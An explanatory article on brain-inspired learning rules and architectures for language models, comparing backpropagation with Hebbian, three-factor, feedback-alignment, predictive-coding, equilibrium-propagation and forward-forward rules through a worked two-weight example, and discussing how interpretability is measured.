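# Brain-inspired learning rules and architectures for interpretable language models, and where the comparison with cortex fails

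## What is borrowed from the brain, and what "interpretable" means

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It uses an artificial neural network, which consists of very many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. An automatic training process sets these strengths, so the engineers who build a model cannot tell just by looking at them why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts. Some researchers have built networks that learn, store memories or connect their units somewhat as brains do, hoping that these networks will be easier to understand.

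### From the neuron to the language model

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It receives them through branching fibres called dendrites and combines them in its cell body. If the combined signal reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a brief pulse, called a spike, down a longer fibre called the axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another, and its strength can change with experience. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025), which presents a brain-inspired language model, gives the human brain about 80 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion synapses. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. It handles much of perception and language, and most comparisons between brains and language models concern it.

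An artificial neuron keeps only the outline of this. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function σ:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose σ turns every negative number into zero. With weights of 0.5 and 0.25 and a bias of −0.5, two inputs of 1 give an output of 0.25. Halving both inputs makes the sum negative, so the output is zero. The weights represent synapses, and the output represents a firing rate. The model leaves out much of what a real neuron does. In their survey of neural computation, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) point out that this simplification discards the cell's changing voltage, and that the dendrites of cortical neurons do nonlinear processing before signals reach the cell body.

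Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The model computes a "query" at the current position, compares it with a "key" at each earlier one, and copies another set of numbers, the "value", mostly from the positions that match best. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It contains the artificial neurons, and "a neuron" in a language model usually means one of these. From the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

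Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced one such computation from end to end in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained a model at OpenAI on Python code, and it had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one feed-forward neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so at the end of the quoted text it finds the opening mark and copies its type.

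Nobody wrote that procedure into the model. It came from training, which starts with random weights and a measure of error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Backpropagation then computes how a small change in each weight would change this error. It begins at the output and works backwards. For the weight w_ij, which connects neuron i to neuron j, the change is proportional to

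−x_i · δ_j, where δ_j = σ′(a_j) · Σ_k w_jk δ_k

Here x_i is the activity of neuron i, a_j is the summed input of neuron j, and δ_j is j's error signal. The second formula computes δ_j from the error signals of all the neurons k that j feeds into. Credit assignment is the problem of finding which connections should change, and in which direction. Backpropagation solves it exactly, but must send information back through the whole network to do so.

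### Three meanings of "local"

Brain-inspired work often describes itself as "local", and the word has at least three meanings.

Local learning restricts which signals may change a connection. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives a criterion: the change should depend only on the activity of the two neurons that the synapse joins, and possibly on one signal broadcast to all neurons. Backpropagation fails this test because the error term δ_j depends on everything downstream of j, which is one reason many neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses it. The Hebbian rule passes because it changes the weight in proportion to x_i · y_j, the product of the two neurons' activities, so neurons that are active together become more strongly connected. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of learning rules for spiking networks, also allows the change to depend on chemical traces at the synapse,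 and counts locality in time as part of local learning. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) observes that many classical local rules are low-order polynomials in the weight and the two activities. It gives practical reasons for seeking such rules, namely less traffic between layers, layers that can update in parallel, and perhaps lower energy use, but none that concerns whether a person can read the result.

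Even here, terms are used loosely. Al Mubasher and Awad's survey includes Forward-Forward, which gives each layer its own objective. Updating a weight then requires no signal from later layers, but it may still require information about the whole layer, which is not available at a single synapse.

Local wiring means that neurons which need to communicate sit close together, and *Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) uses "locality" in this sense. It gives each artificial neuron a position in space and penalises long, strong connections during training, because a longer biological axon uses more energy and takes up more volume. It trains the networks by gradient descent, so the learning is not local.

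In localist coding, the third meaning, each unit represents one concept, whereas a distributed network spreads each concept over many units. *AILA* (2025) describes a "locality dial" that moves a language model between these extremes, and tests it at five settings on a two-layer transformer. Because that model is very small, the paper is more useful as an illustration of this use of the term than as evidence for the method.

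A network can have one of these properties without the others. A network with only short connections may still contain neurons that respond to a dozen unrelated things, and a Hebbian rule may spread one concept over thousands of neurons. Only localist coding is itself a claim about readability, so anyone who expects local learning or local wiring to improve readability has to show that it does.

### Brain-like rules and brain-like structures

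A second, more harmful confusion is between a network's structure (its units, their connections and how they signal) and the rule that changes its weights. Either can resemble the brain without the other, so confusing them makes it unclear what an experiment is evidence for.

A network can borrow its learning rule from the brain without borrowing its structure, or the reverse. Suppose an engineer takes an ordinary network, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and trains it with a brain-like rule. After each prediction, the rule changes each weight by the product of the activity on its two sides, multiplied by a single number, broadcast to the whole network, that records whether the prediction was better or worse than expected. Now suppose a second engineer builds a brain-like structure by laying the neurons out on a sheet, removing all long connections, and letting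 only one neuron in twenty be active at a time, but trains it with standard backpropagation. If the second network is easy to interpret, we learn nothing about whether the first one is.

Al Mubasher and Awad base their whole classification on this point. It lists the same network of spiking neurons twice, once trained with a form of backpropagation that uses a smooth approximation of the all-or-nothing spike, and once with a rule that strengthens a synapse when its input spike arrives just before the output spike and weakens it when the order is reversed. Of the 32 combinations of structure and rule in their survey, 16, including the transformer, use exact gradients of one overall objective, and only six use local plasticity. They selected the 32 as representative examples, so the counts don't show how common each rule is in the field, but the imbalance is consistent with the work on readable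 networks. Gao and colleagues, for instance, trained their model with a standard optimiser and set all but the largest weights to zero after every step. The resulting very sparse connections are brain-like, but the way the model learned its remaining weights is not.

*The Dragon Hatchling* describes a model that combines a fixed set of weights, which can come from backpropagation, with a second set that changes by a Hebbian rule while the model reads. If single synapses in the second set track single concepts, that is a finding about the model's working memory, but it would not show that Hebbian learning had taught the model language.

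### How researchers measure interpretability

The most common measure of interpretability is whether a written description of a unit predicts its activity. A researcher, or now usually another language model, reads passages that activate the unit and writes a short description of it. A judge model then uses the description to predict the unit's activity on other text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) describes the usual forms of the test. The judge may estimate the activity token by token, pick out the passages that contain activating tokens, or decide whether the tokens marked in a passage are the activating ones.

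Scoring a neuron's label on recall alone favors labels that are too broad, while scoring it on precision alone favors labels that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that is active only on pictures of pets. The label "animal" has perfect recall because it covers every picture that activates the neuron, but half of the animals in the example don't activate it. The label "dog" has perfect precision but misses the cat.

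Labels can also score well on a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues compared trained transformers with copies that had random weights. They labelled features rather than neurons, and found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few learned features. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The random networks' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe but of little interest.

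Another approach is to measure the size of a circuit, the part of a network that suffices to produce a given behaviour. Gao and colleagues count each neuron, and each channel through which a part of the model reads or writes, as a node. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. They search for the smallest set of nodes that can still do the task when every other node is frozen at its average activity. For the quotation-mark task, 12 nodes and 9 edges are enough. They are right to call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability, since a circuit with nine edges can still be hard to understand. So they also worked through three circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day each, and they chose those three because they looked simple.

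Ablation, which means switching a part off, checks whether an account is true of the network. If a circuit is sufficient, the behaviour survives when everything else is off. If it is necessary, the behaviour fails when only the circuit is off. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, combined ablation with labels, for single weights. They set a weight to zero throughout a text and measured the damage to the model's predictions. Then they restored the weight only where its label applied:

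recovery = 1 − (error with the weight restored where the label applies − normal error) / (error with the weight off everywhere − normal error)

If a label is good, restoring the weight only where the label applies recovers nearly all of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else recovers almost none. A weight passed if the first fraction was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and the label applied to no more than half of all positions.

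Their results also show how much a favourable choice of text can flatter a model. In the sparse model of Gao and colleagues, 37% of the nonzero weights passed on the same text that had produced the labels, but only 15% passed reliably across ten fresh samples. In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model, the figure fell from 12% to 0.4%. On the original text the sparse model looked about three times as readable as the ordinary one. On fresh text the ratio was nearly forty to one. (The two models differ in more than sparsity. For a pair with the same architecture, the reliable rates were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.)

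Hand-picked examples are weak evidence for the same reason, and they usually show what activates a neuron but not what the neuron then does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that makes a model more likely to output "John" in two unrelated settings, questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

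Pictures of tidy networks need the same caution. Liu and colleagues present the ability to see modules "with the naked eye" as the attraction of their method. But the thickness of each line in their diagrams is proportional to the connection's weight, and they note that the weakest lines are too thin to see. One of their networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Its diagram shows three parallel modules, which a reader could easily mistake for spare copies. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the modules vote on the answer, which can't be learned from the diagram alone.

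Researchers also disagree about how readable ordinary models already are. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an early model, GPT-2 XL. With newer tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For a larger and more recent model, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) puts the share at roughly 90%, counting strong positive and strong negative activity separately, and grants that the number depends on what one counts as "one thing". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that this definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Other work also supports the view that ordinary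 neurons are interpretable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that labels for an ordinary model's neurons can be used to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is a lenient comparison, but they also had a judge simulate the neurons' strong activity from the labels alone, and this undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neurons off. Brain-inspired models therefore have to beat a much higher baseline than in 2023.

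### The argument to be tested

The hope behind this research can be put as a short argument:

1. Brains have some property X, such as sparse activity or specialised modules.
2. X makes a network easier to understand.
3. So a language model that has X will be easier to understand.

Liu and colleagues reason about modules in almost the same way, though they say only that modules "may" make interpretation much easier. In *Lost in Translation*, Tosato, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues (2024) recommend sparse connections and modules for different reasons. They think these features might give neuroscientists better models of the brain and make AI more human-like.

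The first premise, that the brain has X, matters less than it seems to. If X makes networks easier to understand, a model with X will be easier to understand whether or not any brain has X. The brain is useful as a source of candidates for X and as some evidence that a system can have X and still be highly capable. That evidence is only as good as the match between the property in cortex and the property in the model, and it applies only to the brain's way of learning, which the model may not share. The brain also offers little support for the second premise, that X makes networks easier to understand, since Tosato and colleagues note that its neurons also respond to a mixture of meanings to some degree.

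The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which experiments on artificial networks can test directly. These experiments must compare the brain-inspired model with an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, since a weaker model may be easier to interpret only because it does less.

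## How learning rules without backpropagation assign credit

The smallest network that poses the credit assignment problem is a chain of an input x, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. Without a nonlinear function, the hidden activity is h = w₁x and the output is y = w₂h. With x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.8, the hidden activity is 0.5 and the output is 0.4. If the target t is 1, the error e = t − y is 0.6. Raising either weight would reduce the error, and a learning rule must determine how much to change each one.

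Backpropagation follows the gradient of half the squared error:

Δw₂ ∝ e · h = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

Δw₁ ∝ w₂ · e · x = 0.8 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.48

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the actual changes are these numbers times a small learning rate. The first weight changes more because the output is more sensitive to it. A small increase in w₁ raises the output by 0.8 times that increase, compared with 0.5 times for w₂.

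### What backpropagation would need from cortex

Most objections to backpropagation as an account of cortex concern the formula for Δw₁.

The best-known objection is that backpropagation needs copied weights. Finding Δw₁ requires multiplying the error by 0.8, the strength of a different synapse further along. A chemical synapse passes signals one way, so the error would need a return path with its own synapses, and each would have to keep matching the corresponding forward synapse as it changed. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, trace the name "weight transport problem" to Stephen Grossberg. They also reject the idea of sending the error backwards along axons, because signals travel that way orders of magnitude too slowly. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in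 the Brain*, add that two-way connections between cortical neurons are more common than chance would produce, but not universal.

Backpropagation also requires errors to be transmitted exactly. Each hidden neuron needs its own signed error, separate from its activity. In an ordinary artificial network, the connections carry only activity, and a separate program computes the errors. The error formula also includes the slope of each neuron's response, and a neuron that either spikes or stays silent has no obvious slope.

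Timing is another problem with backpropagation, because activity has to run forward through all the layers before errors run backward through them. Jaiswal, Datta and Makin (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm*, point out that this is also a problem for hardware designers, since the network can't take in a steady stream of data if each weight update has to interrupt it.

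Finally, the formula for Δw₁ contains x, the input that arrived before the network produced any output. The synapse, or something near it, must store that input until the error comes back.

### The plain Hebbian rule

The Hebbian rule meets none of these objections, because it uses no error:

Δw_ij ∝ x_i · y_j

In the chain, Δw₁ ∝ x · h = 0.5 and Δw₂ ∝ h · y = 0.2. Both weights increase, which is correct for this target, but they would increase by the same amounts if the target were zero.

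The updates also don't stop when the output reaches the target, because a stronger connection makes the two neurons more active together, which strengthens the connection again. With a learning rate of 0.1, the chain's output passes the target at the seventh update and is almost 2 after the tenth. *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) describes the same loop in larger networks, where it eventually drives many weights to infinity.

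Some stabilised versions of the rule converge on the principal components of the input, the directions in which the data vary most. These can summarise the data usefully, but a hidden neuron trained this way gets no information about whether its activity helped or harmed the output, so the rule does not solve credit assignment.

### Three-factor rules

A three-factor rule adds a signal M that says how things went:

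Δw_ij ∝ M · x_i · g(y_j)

Here g(y_j) is some simple function of the receiving neuron's activity. In the simplest version, M is one number for the whole network, and a neuromodulator (a chemical that reaches many synapses at once) could carry it. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) explains that the neurons or synapses in such models usually behave a little randomly, and if the error falls, the weights change to make the same activity more likely next time.

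The chain shows why this method works, though it is slow. Suppose the hidden activity h jitters by 0.1 in either direction, M is the resulting fall in half the squared error, and g is the jitter. When h rises to 0.6, the output is 0.48 and half the squared error falls from 0.18 to 0.1352, so M/g is 0.448. When h drops to 0.4, half the squared error rises to 0.2312. M and g are then both negative, so M/g is 0.512, which also favors raising h. The average is 0.48, the same value backpropagation gives for w₁, and the method doesn't need a copy of w₂.

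If the output neuron also jitters by 0.1, M reflects both disturbances, and the hidden neuron cannot separate them. Over the four combinations, the estimate for w₁ still averages 0.48, but it ranges from −0.12 to 1.24, so a single trial is unreliable. Every further neuron adds more noise. This is why, as Lillicrap and colleagues explain, learning from a single broadcast number slows down so much as a network grows.

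Three-factor rules of this kind therefore need no copied weights, no error for each neuron and no backward pass. They keep a mild form of the storage problem, since a synapse has to retain a trace of its recent activity until M arrives. They also assign credit less precisely. A third factor with a different value for each neuron would restore that precision, but the network would then have to compute those values.

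### Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment, the method of Lillicrap and colleagues, computes it by sending the error back through random connections that never change. Where backpropagation multiplies the error by the forward weights, feedback alignment multiplies it by a fixed random matrix B:

backpropagation: δ = Wᵀe

feedback alignment: δ = Be

In the chain, B is a single number b, so Δw₁ ∝ b · e · x, while Δw₂ ∝ e · h as before. If b = −0.3, which has the wrong sign, the first update changes w₁ by −0.18, in the wrong direction, and w₂ by 0.30.

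At first, w₁ falls through zero, the output turns negative, and the error climbs from 0.6 to about 1.4. But w₂ changes in proportion to e · h, so once h is negative, w₂ falls too. When w₁ reaches about −0.85, w₂ passes through zero and takes on the sign of the feedback. From then on, the feedback pushes w₁ in the direction that reduces the error, and the output rises to the target.

The end point can be calculated from the ratio of the weight changes, which is always Δw₂/Δw₁ = w₁/b. With small steps, w₂ − w₁²/(2b) therefore stays at its starting value of 0.8 + 0.25/0.6, or about 1.217. Learning stops when w₁w₂ = 1, and the only pair that satisfies both conditions is w₁ ≈ −1.12 and w₂ ≈ −0.89. Backpropagation would have kept both weights positive.

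*Convergence Analysis and Implicit Regularization of Feedback Alignment for Deep Linear Networks* (Girotti, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2021) studies the same two-weight chain and proves that in continuous time the product of the weights reaches the target from any starting point. The proof takes b to be positive, but reversing the sign of both weights turns the negative case into the positive one. Lillicrap and colleagues describe the same flow of information in larger networks, where the fixed feedback shapes the early weights, these shape the hidden activity, and the hidden activity shapes the later weights until they resemble the feedback. *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks* (2023) derives a matching of signs in the output layer of networks with a single output.

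A chain with one hidden neuron is a hard test of random feedback, because the feedback signal can only point the same way as backpropagation's or the opposite way. With many hidden neurons, the random signal typically starts at about 90 degrees to backpropagation's, and any smaller angle helps the network learn. In experiments by Lillicrap and colleagues, the angle soon shrank but never reached zero.

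Feedback alignment removes the need for copied weights, but it still needs a separate error signal for every neuron, and that signal has to change the synapses without disturbing the neuron's ordinary activity. According to *Deep Supervised Learning Using Local Errors*, the network must also hold its state until activity has reached the output and an error has come back. This timing objection is weaker here, since Lillicrap and colleagues trained one network in which the forward and feedback paths ran continuously at the same time.

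The method also has theoretical limits. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) notes that it does not directly minimise the target loss, and that without regularisation (an extra penalty on the weights) the alignment may fade as networks get wider. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* reports that performance worsens as networks get deeper. Each extra layer puts another random matrix between the error and the early weights.

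### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of perception, in which the brain constantly predicts its input and passes on only what it failed to predict. As a learning rule for the chain, it gives each neuron a partner that holds the difference between the neuron's activity and the value predicted by the layer before:

ε_h = h − w₁x

ε_y = y − w₂h

The network then adjusts its activity to reduce an energy, which here is half the sum of the squared errors. If nothing constrains the output, both errors settle at zero, with h at 0.5 and y at 0.4, as in an ordinary network.

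To teach the network, set the output to the target and leave it there. Now something has to give. The hidden activity feels two forces, one from its own prediction error and one from the error at the output:

dh/dt = −ε_h + w₂ε_y

It comes to rest where they balance, at h = (w₁x + w₂t)/(1 + w₂²) = 1.3/1.64, or 0.793. This leaves ε_h = 0.293 and ε_y = 0.366. Only then do the weights change:

Δw₁ ∝ ε_h · x = 0.293

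Δw₂ ∝ ε_y · h = 0.366 × 0.793 = 0.290

The rule counts as Hebbian because each weight change is the product of the activities at the two ends of the connection. It avoids the runaway weight growth of the plain Hebbian rule because one of those activities is a prediction error, which is zero when the prediction is right.

At rest, ε_h equals w₂ε_y. Whittington and Bogacz showed in their 2017 paper that this is backpropagation's formula for passing errors back, with ε in place of δ. The values differ from backpropagation's because the hidden activity has risen to 0.793, which reduces the output error from 0.6 to 0.366. Backpropagation changes w₁ by 1.6 times as much as w₂, while predictive coding changes them almost equally. As vectors, the two methods' updates are about 13 degrees apart.

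Predictive coding meets several of the objections to backpropagation. The network computes its own errors, and the same equations apply whether or not a target is present, so it needs no outside signal to mark a learning phase. It also doesn't have to store earlier activity, because everything the update needs is available when the update happens. However, the input and target must stay in place while the network settles, which delays the update.

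In the equations, w₂ carries predictions in one direction and errors in the other, so two sets of synapses must have the same weights. Both sets change by the product of the same two activities, which keeps them equal if they start equal. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* credits an early version of this idea to David Zipser and David Rumelhart, but objects that it still produces identical forward and feedback weights, which had seemed implausible in the first place.

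The design requires a one-to-one connection between each error neuron and its partner, but Whittington and Bogacz wrote in their 2019 review that there is no evidence for such wiring in the neocortex. Predictions also have to pass through the error neurons, so in a network of L layers a prediction crosses 2L − 1 synapses instead of L − 1.

One variant drops the separate error neurons and places the error in the apical dendrites, the long branches of the cortex's pyramidal cells that receive much of the feedback from higher areas. But small inhibitory cells must learn to predict that feedback, and the model again trains them through one-to-one links. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* keeps the error neurons and describes more of the biology. In its model, a synapse changes by the product of its input rate and the gap between the voltage of the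 cell body and the value the dendrite predicts. With ideal local connections and very fast neurons, this rule has the same structure as backpropagation.

### Equilibrium propagation

The difference between two states of the network can also carry an error, with no neuron devoted to it. Start from backpropagation's update for the chain's second weight and multiply it out:

e · h = t · h − y · h = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30

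The 0.2 is the plain Hebbian change from earlier, now with a minus sign. The 0.5 is the Hebbian change with the output set to the target. A network could therefore learn in two steps, a method called contrastive Hebbian learning. It first weakens connections between neurons that are active together while it produces its own output, then strengthens those between neurons that are active together while the output is set to the target. If connections run both ways, the target also influences the hidden activity, and the same two steps can train the weights in earlier layers.

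Equilibrium propagation refines it by nudging the output slightly towards the target instead of forcing it all the way. The network first settles freely to a minimum of its energy E. Then it settles again with β times the loss added, where β is small. The update compares the two resting states:

ΔW ∝ −(1/β) · [∂E/∂W in the nudged state − ∂E/∂W in the free state]

The classic choice of E is the energy of a Hopfield network, in which every connection has the same weight in both directions. For this energy, the formula reduces to a difference between two Hebbian products. The Hopfield energy doesn't suit the worked example, because feedback from the output would raise the hidden activity even without a target, and the chain would settle at an output of 1.11 instead of 0.4. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) uses equilibrium propagation with the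 energy of predictive coding, which leaves the free output at 0.4.

With β = 0.1, the hidden activity moves from 0.5 to 0.541 and the output from 0.4 to 0.485. Dividing by β gives updates of 0.412 for w₁ and 0.279 for w₂. With β = 0.01 they are 0.472 and 0.298, close to backpropagation's 0.48 and 0.30. A centred version nudges the output once towards the target and once away from it, then compares the two states. At β = 0.1 this gives 0.493 and 0.298, much closer to backpropagation's values than a single nudge of the same size. Salvatori and Forasassi explain that, in general, the bias shrinks with β for a single nudge and with β² for a centred one, though the centred version requires another round of settling.

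With the Hopfield energy, equilibrium propagation needs no separate channel for errors, since the same neurons follow the same equations throughout. It still needs copied weights, in an especially strict form, because the standard guarantee that the network settles requires the connection from i to j to equal the connection from j to i. Each cortical neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory in all its outputs, a regularity called Dale's law. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, point out that a network containing both kinds must therefore have asymmetric weights and may have no energy function.

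The separate phases also remain. Every synapse has to weaken in one phase and strengthen in the other, so it needs a signal indicating which phase is under way. In their 2019 review, Whittington and Bogacz say it is unclear whether the brain has such a signal, and mention slow brain rhythms as a candidate. A synapse must also either store the free state or update from it immediately. The energy function of predictive coding avoids this last problem because all errors are zero in the free state, which leaves nothing to subtract, but it requires error neurons again.

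### When the settling rules match backpropagation

Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation both come close to the true gradient under certain conditions, and Millidge and colleagues gave one proof that covers both. They split the total energy into an internal part I and the loss L at the output, weighted by λ:

E = I + λL

Let the network settle without a target. It is now at a minimum of I, so the internal energy exerts no force on any neuron. Add the target, and in the first instant the only force comes from the loss:

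dx/dt = −λ · ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activity of all the neurons. Each neuron's activity therefore starts to move in the direction given by the error signal that backpropagation would have sent it. In the chain, ε_h is zero when the target arrives, so the hidden activity starts to rise at a rate of w₂e = 0.48.

After that first instant, the match with backpropagation gets worse. As the hidden activity moves away from 0.5, its own prediction error begins to pull it back, and by the time it settles it has moved by 0.293. A network that learns from the first movement gets backpropagation's gradient exactly, but the signal takes time to reach each layer, so the network needs elaborate control over when each layer learns. If learning starts only after the network has settled, all the weights can change together, but the result only approximates the gradient. The error grows roughly in proportion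 to the distance between the two resting states, as long as that distance is small.

One way to keep the distance small is to weaken the target's influence. In Whittington and Bogacz's predictive coding network, the output layer has a variance that expresses how loosely the output must fit its prediction. With this variance at 100 and a learning rate 100 times larger to compensate, the chain's updates become 0.477 and 0.301. Millidge and colleagues did the equivalent, with λ = 0.01, in a four-layer network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The cosine between its updates and backpropagation's, which is 1 for identical directions, never fell below 0.999. However, the network then learns from very small differences in activity, and Whittington and Bogacz concede that this is less plausible in real tissue, where noise could obscure them.

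Predictive coding also matches backpropagation more closely as the network's predictions improve. If the chain's target is moved from 1 to 0.41, the output is nearly right. Backpropagation then gives changes of 0.0080 and 0.0050, and predictive coding gives 0.0049 and 0.0031. Predictive coding's changes are smaller, but their ratio is 1.58, compared with 1.6 for backpropagation.

Width can have a similar effect. For a linear network with a single output, the energy after settling equals the ordinary loss divided by a factor s, and for one hidden layer s is 1 plus the sum of the squared output weights. In the chain, s = 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. Dividing backpropagation's updates by 1.64 gives 0.293 for w₁, as before, but only 0.183 for w₂. The remaining 0.107 of the w₂ update arises because s depends on w₂, so the network can lower its energy partly by enlarging that weight. In *On the Infinite Width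 and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) proved that when the weights scale suitably with width, s approaches 1 and the relative difference from backpropagation shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. Their proof covers linear networks, but they also measured close agreement in wide nonlinear ones, including transformers. They suggest that the brain, which is much wider than it is deep, might exploit this.

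These results show that local weight changes can add up to the gradient, which many people had thought impossible. But they still rely on networks with matching weights in both directions, and none of them shows that cortex learns this way.

### Forward-forward

Forward-forward, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, trains each layer to tell real examples from false ones instead of using the gradient of a shared objective. A false example might be a corrupted image or, as Jaiswal and colleagues describe, an image paired with the wrong label. A network that recognises correct pairs can classify an image by trying every label.

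A layer's score, called its goodness, is the sum of its squared activities. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives the probability that the layer assigns to an example being real as

p = σ(Σ_j y_j² − θ)

where σ is here the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and θ is a threshold. Training raises p on real examples and lowers it on false ones. Differentiating this formula, for neurons that are active and leaving out a constant factor of 2, gives the weight changes:

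real example: Δw_ij ∝ (1 − p) · x_i · y_j

false example: Δw_ij ∝ −p · x_i · y_j

This is a Hebbian rule that reverses sign for false examples and includes a third factor reflecting how wrong the layer still is. Each layer computes this factor separately, and all its neurons share it.

Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026), in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective*, derived the sum of squares from a simple statistical model. In the model, the inputs to the neurons are equally likely to point in any direction, but they are larger on average for real examples than for false ones. The sum of squares is then the best single number for telling the two apart. For 64 neurons whose inputs have a standard deviation of 1 for false examples and 1.3 for real ones, the average sum is 64 for false examples and 108 for real ones, and the best threshold is about 82. The conditions for this result held poorly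 in the trained networks they measured.

In forward-forward, the chain's hidden neuron has a goodness of 0.25. With θ = 1, p is 0.32, and w₁ changes by 0.34 if the example is real and by −0.16 if it is false. The update does not use the target of 1. Before passing its activity on, a layer must also normalise it to a standard length, since otherwise the next layer could use the length to tell real examples from false ones without learning anything. After normalisation, a single neuron's activity is always 1 or −1, so the output neuron receives no information about how strong the input was. Forward-forward therefore works only with layers of several neurons, where normalisation removes the overall strength of the activity but keeps its pattern.

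The rule needs no copied weights and sends no errors between layers. Jaiswal and colleagues explain this by treating each layer as a complete small network whose output weights are fixed and equal, so there are no changing downstream weights to copy. No layer has to store its activity for a later backward pass. However, the rule still needs two kinds of pass, and every synapse needs a signal indicating whether the current example is real, because the sign of its change depends on it. Each layer must also add up its squared activities and make the result available to each of its synapses.

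A layer trained on its own objective can also lower its loss without learning better features. In one version of forward-forward, the loss depends on the difference between the goodness of a real example and that of a false one. If these are 1.2 and 1.0, doubling all the weights turns them into 4.8 and 4.0. The difference quadruples and the loss drops, but the layer separates the two examples no better than before. In Giannitrapani and Frezza's experiments, this inflation reached a factor of 133. Limiting it to 1.4 with a fixed threshold did not improve the features, but using a measure of goodness that ignores the overall scale of the weights did.

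### Searching for rules automatically

People designed all the rules described so far by hand. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* describes a program that searches for new ones. For each layer, the program lists products of at most four factors, which are quantities available nearby, such as the layer's input, weights and output. A weighted sum of these products serves as the layer's private loss. The program trains many small networks on these losses, measures how well they do on the real task, adjusts the weighting and starts again with fresh networks. It favours solutions with few terms, so the resulting formula is readable. An earlier search, *Meta-learning biologically plausible plasticity rules with random feedback pathways*, kept the random feedback of feedback alignment and looked for better plasticity rules to use with it.

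The researchers can choose which layers' quantities each layer can use. In the classification experiment, the first of three layers could use its own quantities and those of the second layer, but not the output or the correct answer. The formula that emerged for the first layer includes terms with the second layer's weights and activity, and the researchers interpret these terms as a substitute for backpropagation's return path. The rule is therefore local only in a loose sense, because a synapse in the first layer would need information about synapses in the second. When each layer could use only its own quantities, classification got worse, but image reconstruction did not.

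The tests used tiny networks and, for classification, a single row of pixels from each image. Even with all the layers visible, the search failed to rediscover backpropagation, though its list included the necessary terms. The search also still needs backpropagation, which it runs through the whole course of training to work out how to adjust the weighting. This dependence is not an objection to the rules it finds.

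The paper calls its rules "interpretable", and they are easier to interpret than the rules found by earlier searches, which were themselves neural networks. The word describes the formula that changes the weights. A person can read the whole formula without knowing what any neuron in the trained network responds to. The same is true of backpropagation's one-line formula.

### Why matching the gradient does not make features readable

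A local rule that reproduces backpropagation's gradient exactly can't produce a network that is easier to interpret than the one backpropagation produces. Suppose two copies of a network start from the same weights and see the same examples in the same order, but one is trained with backpropagation and the other with the local rule. Every update is identical, so the trained networks are identical too, including any neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The local rule may still be a better theory of the brain, or run more efficiently on special hardware.

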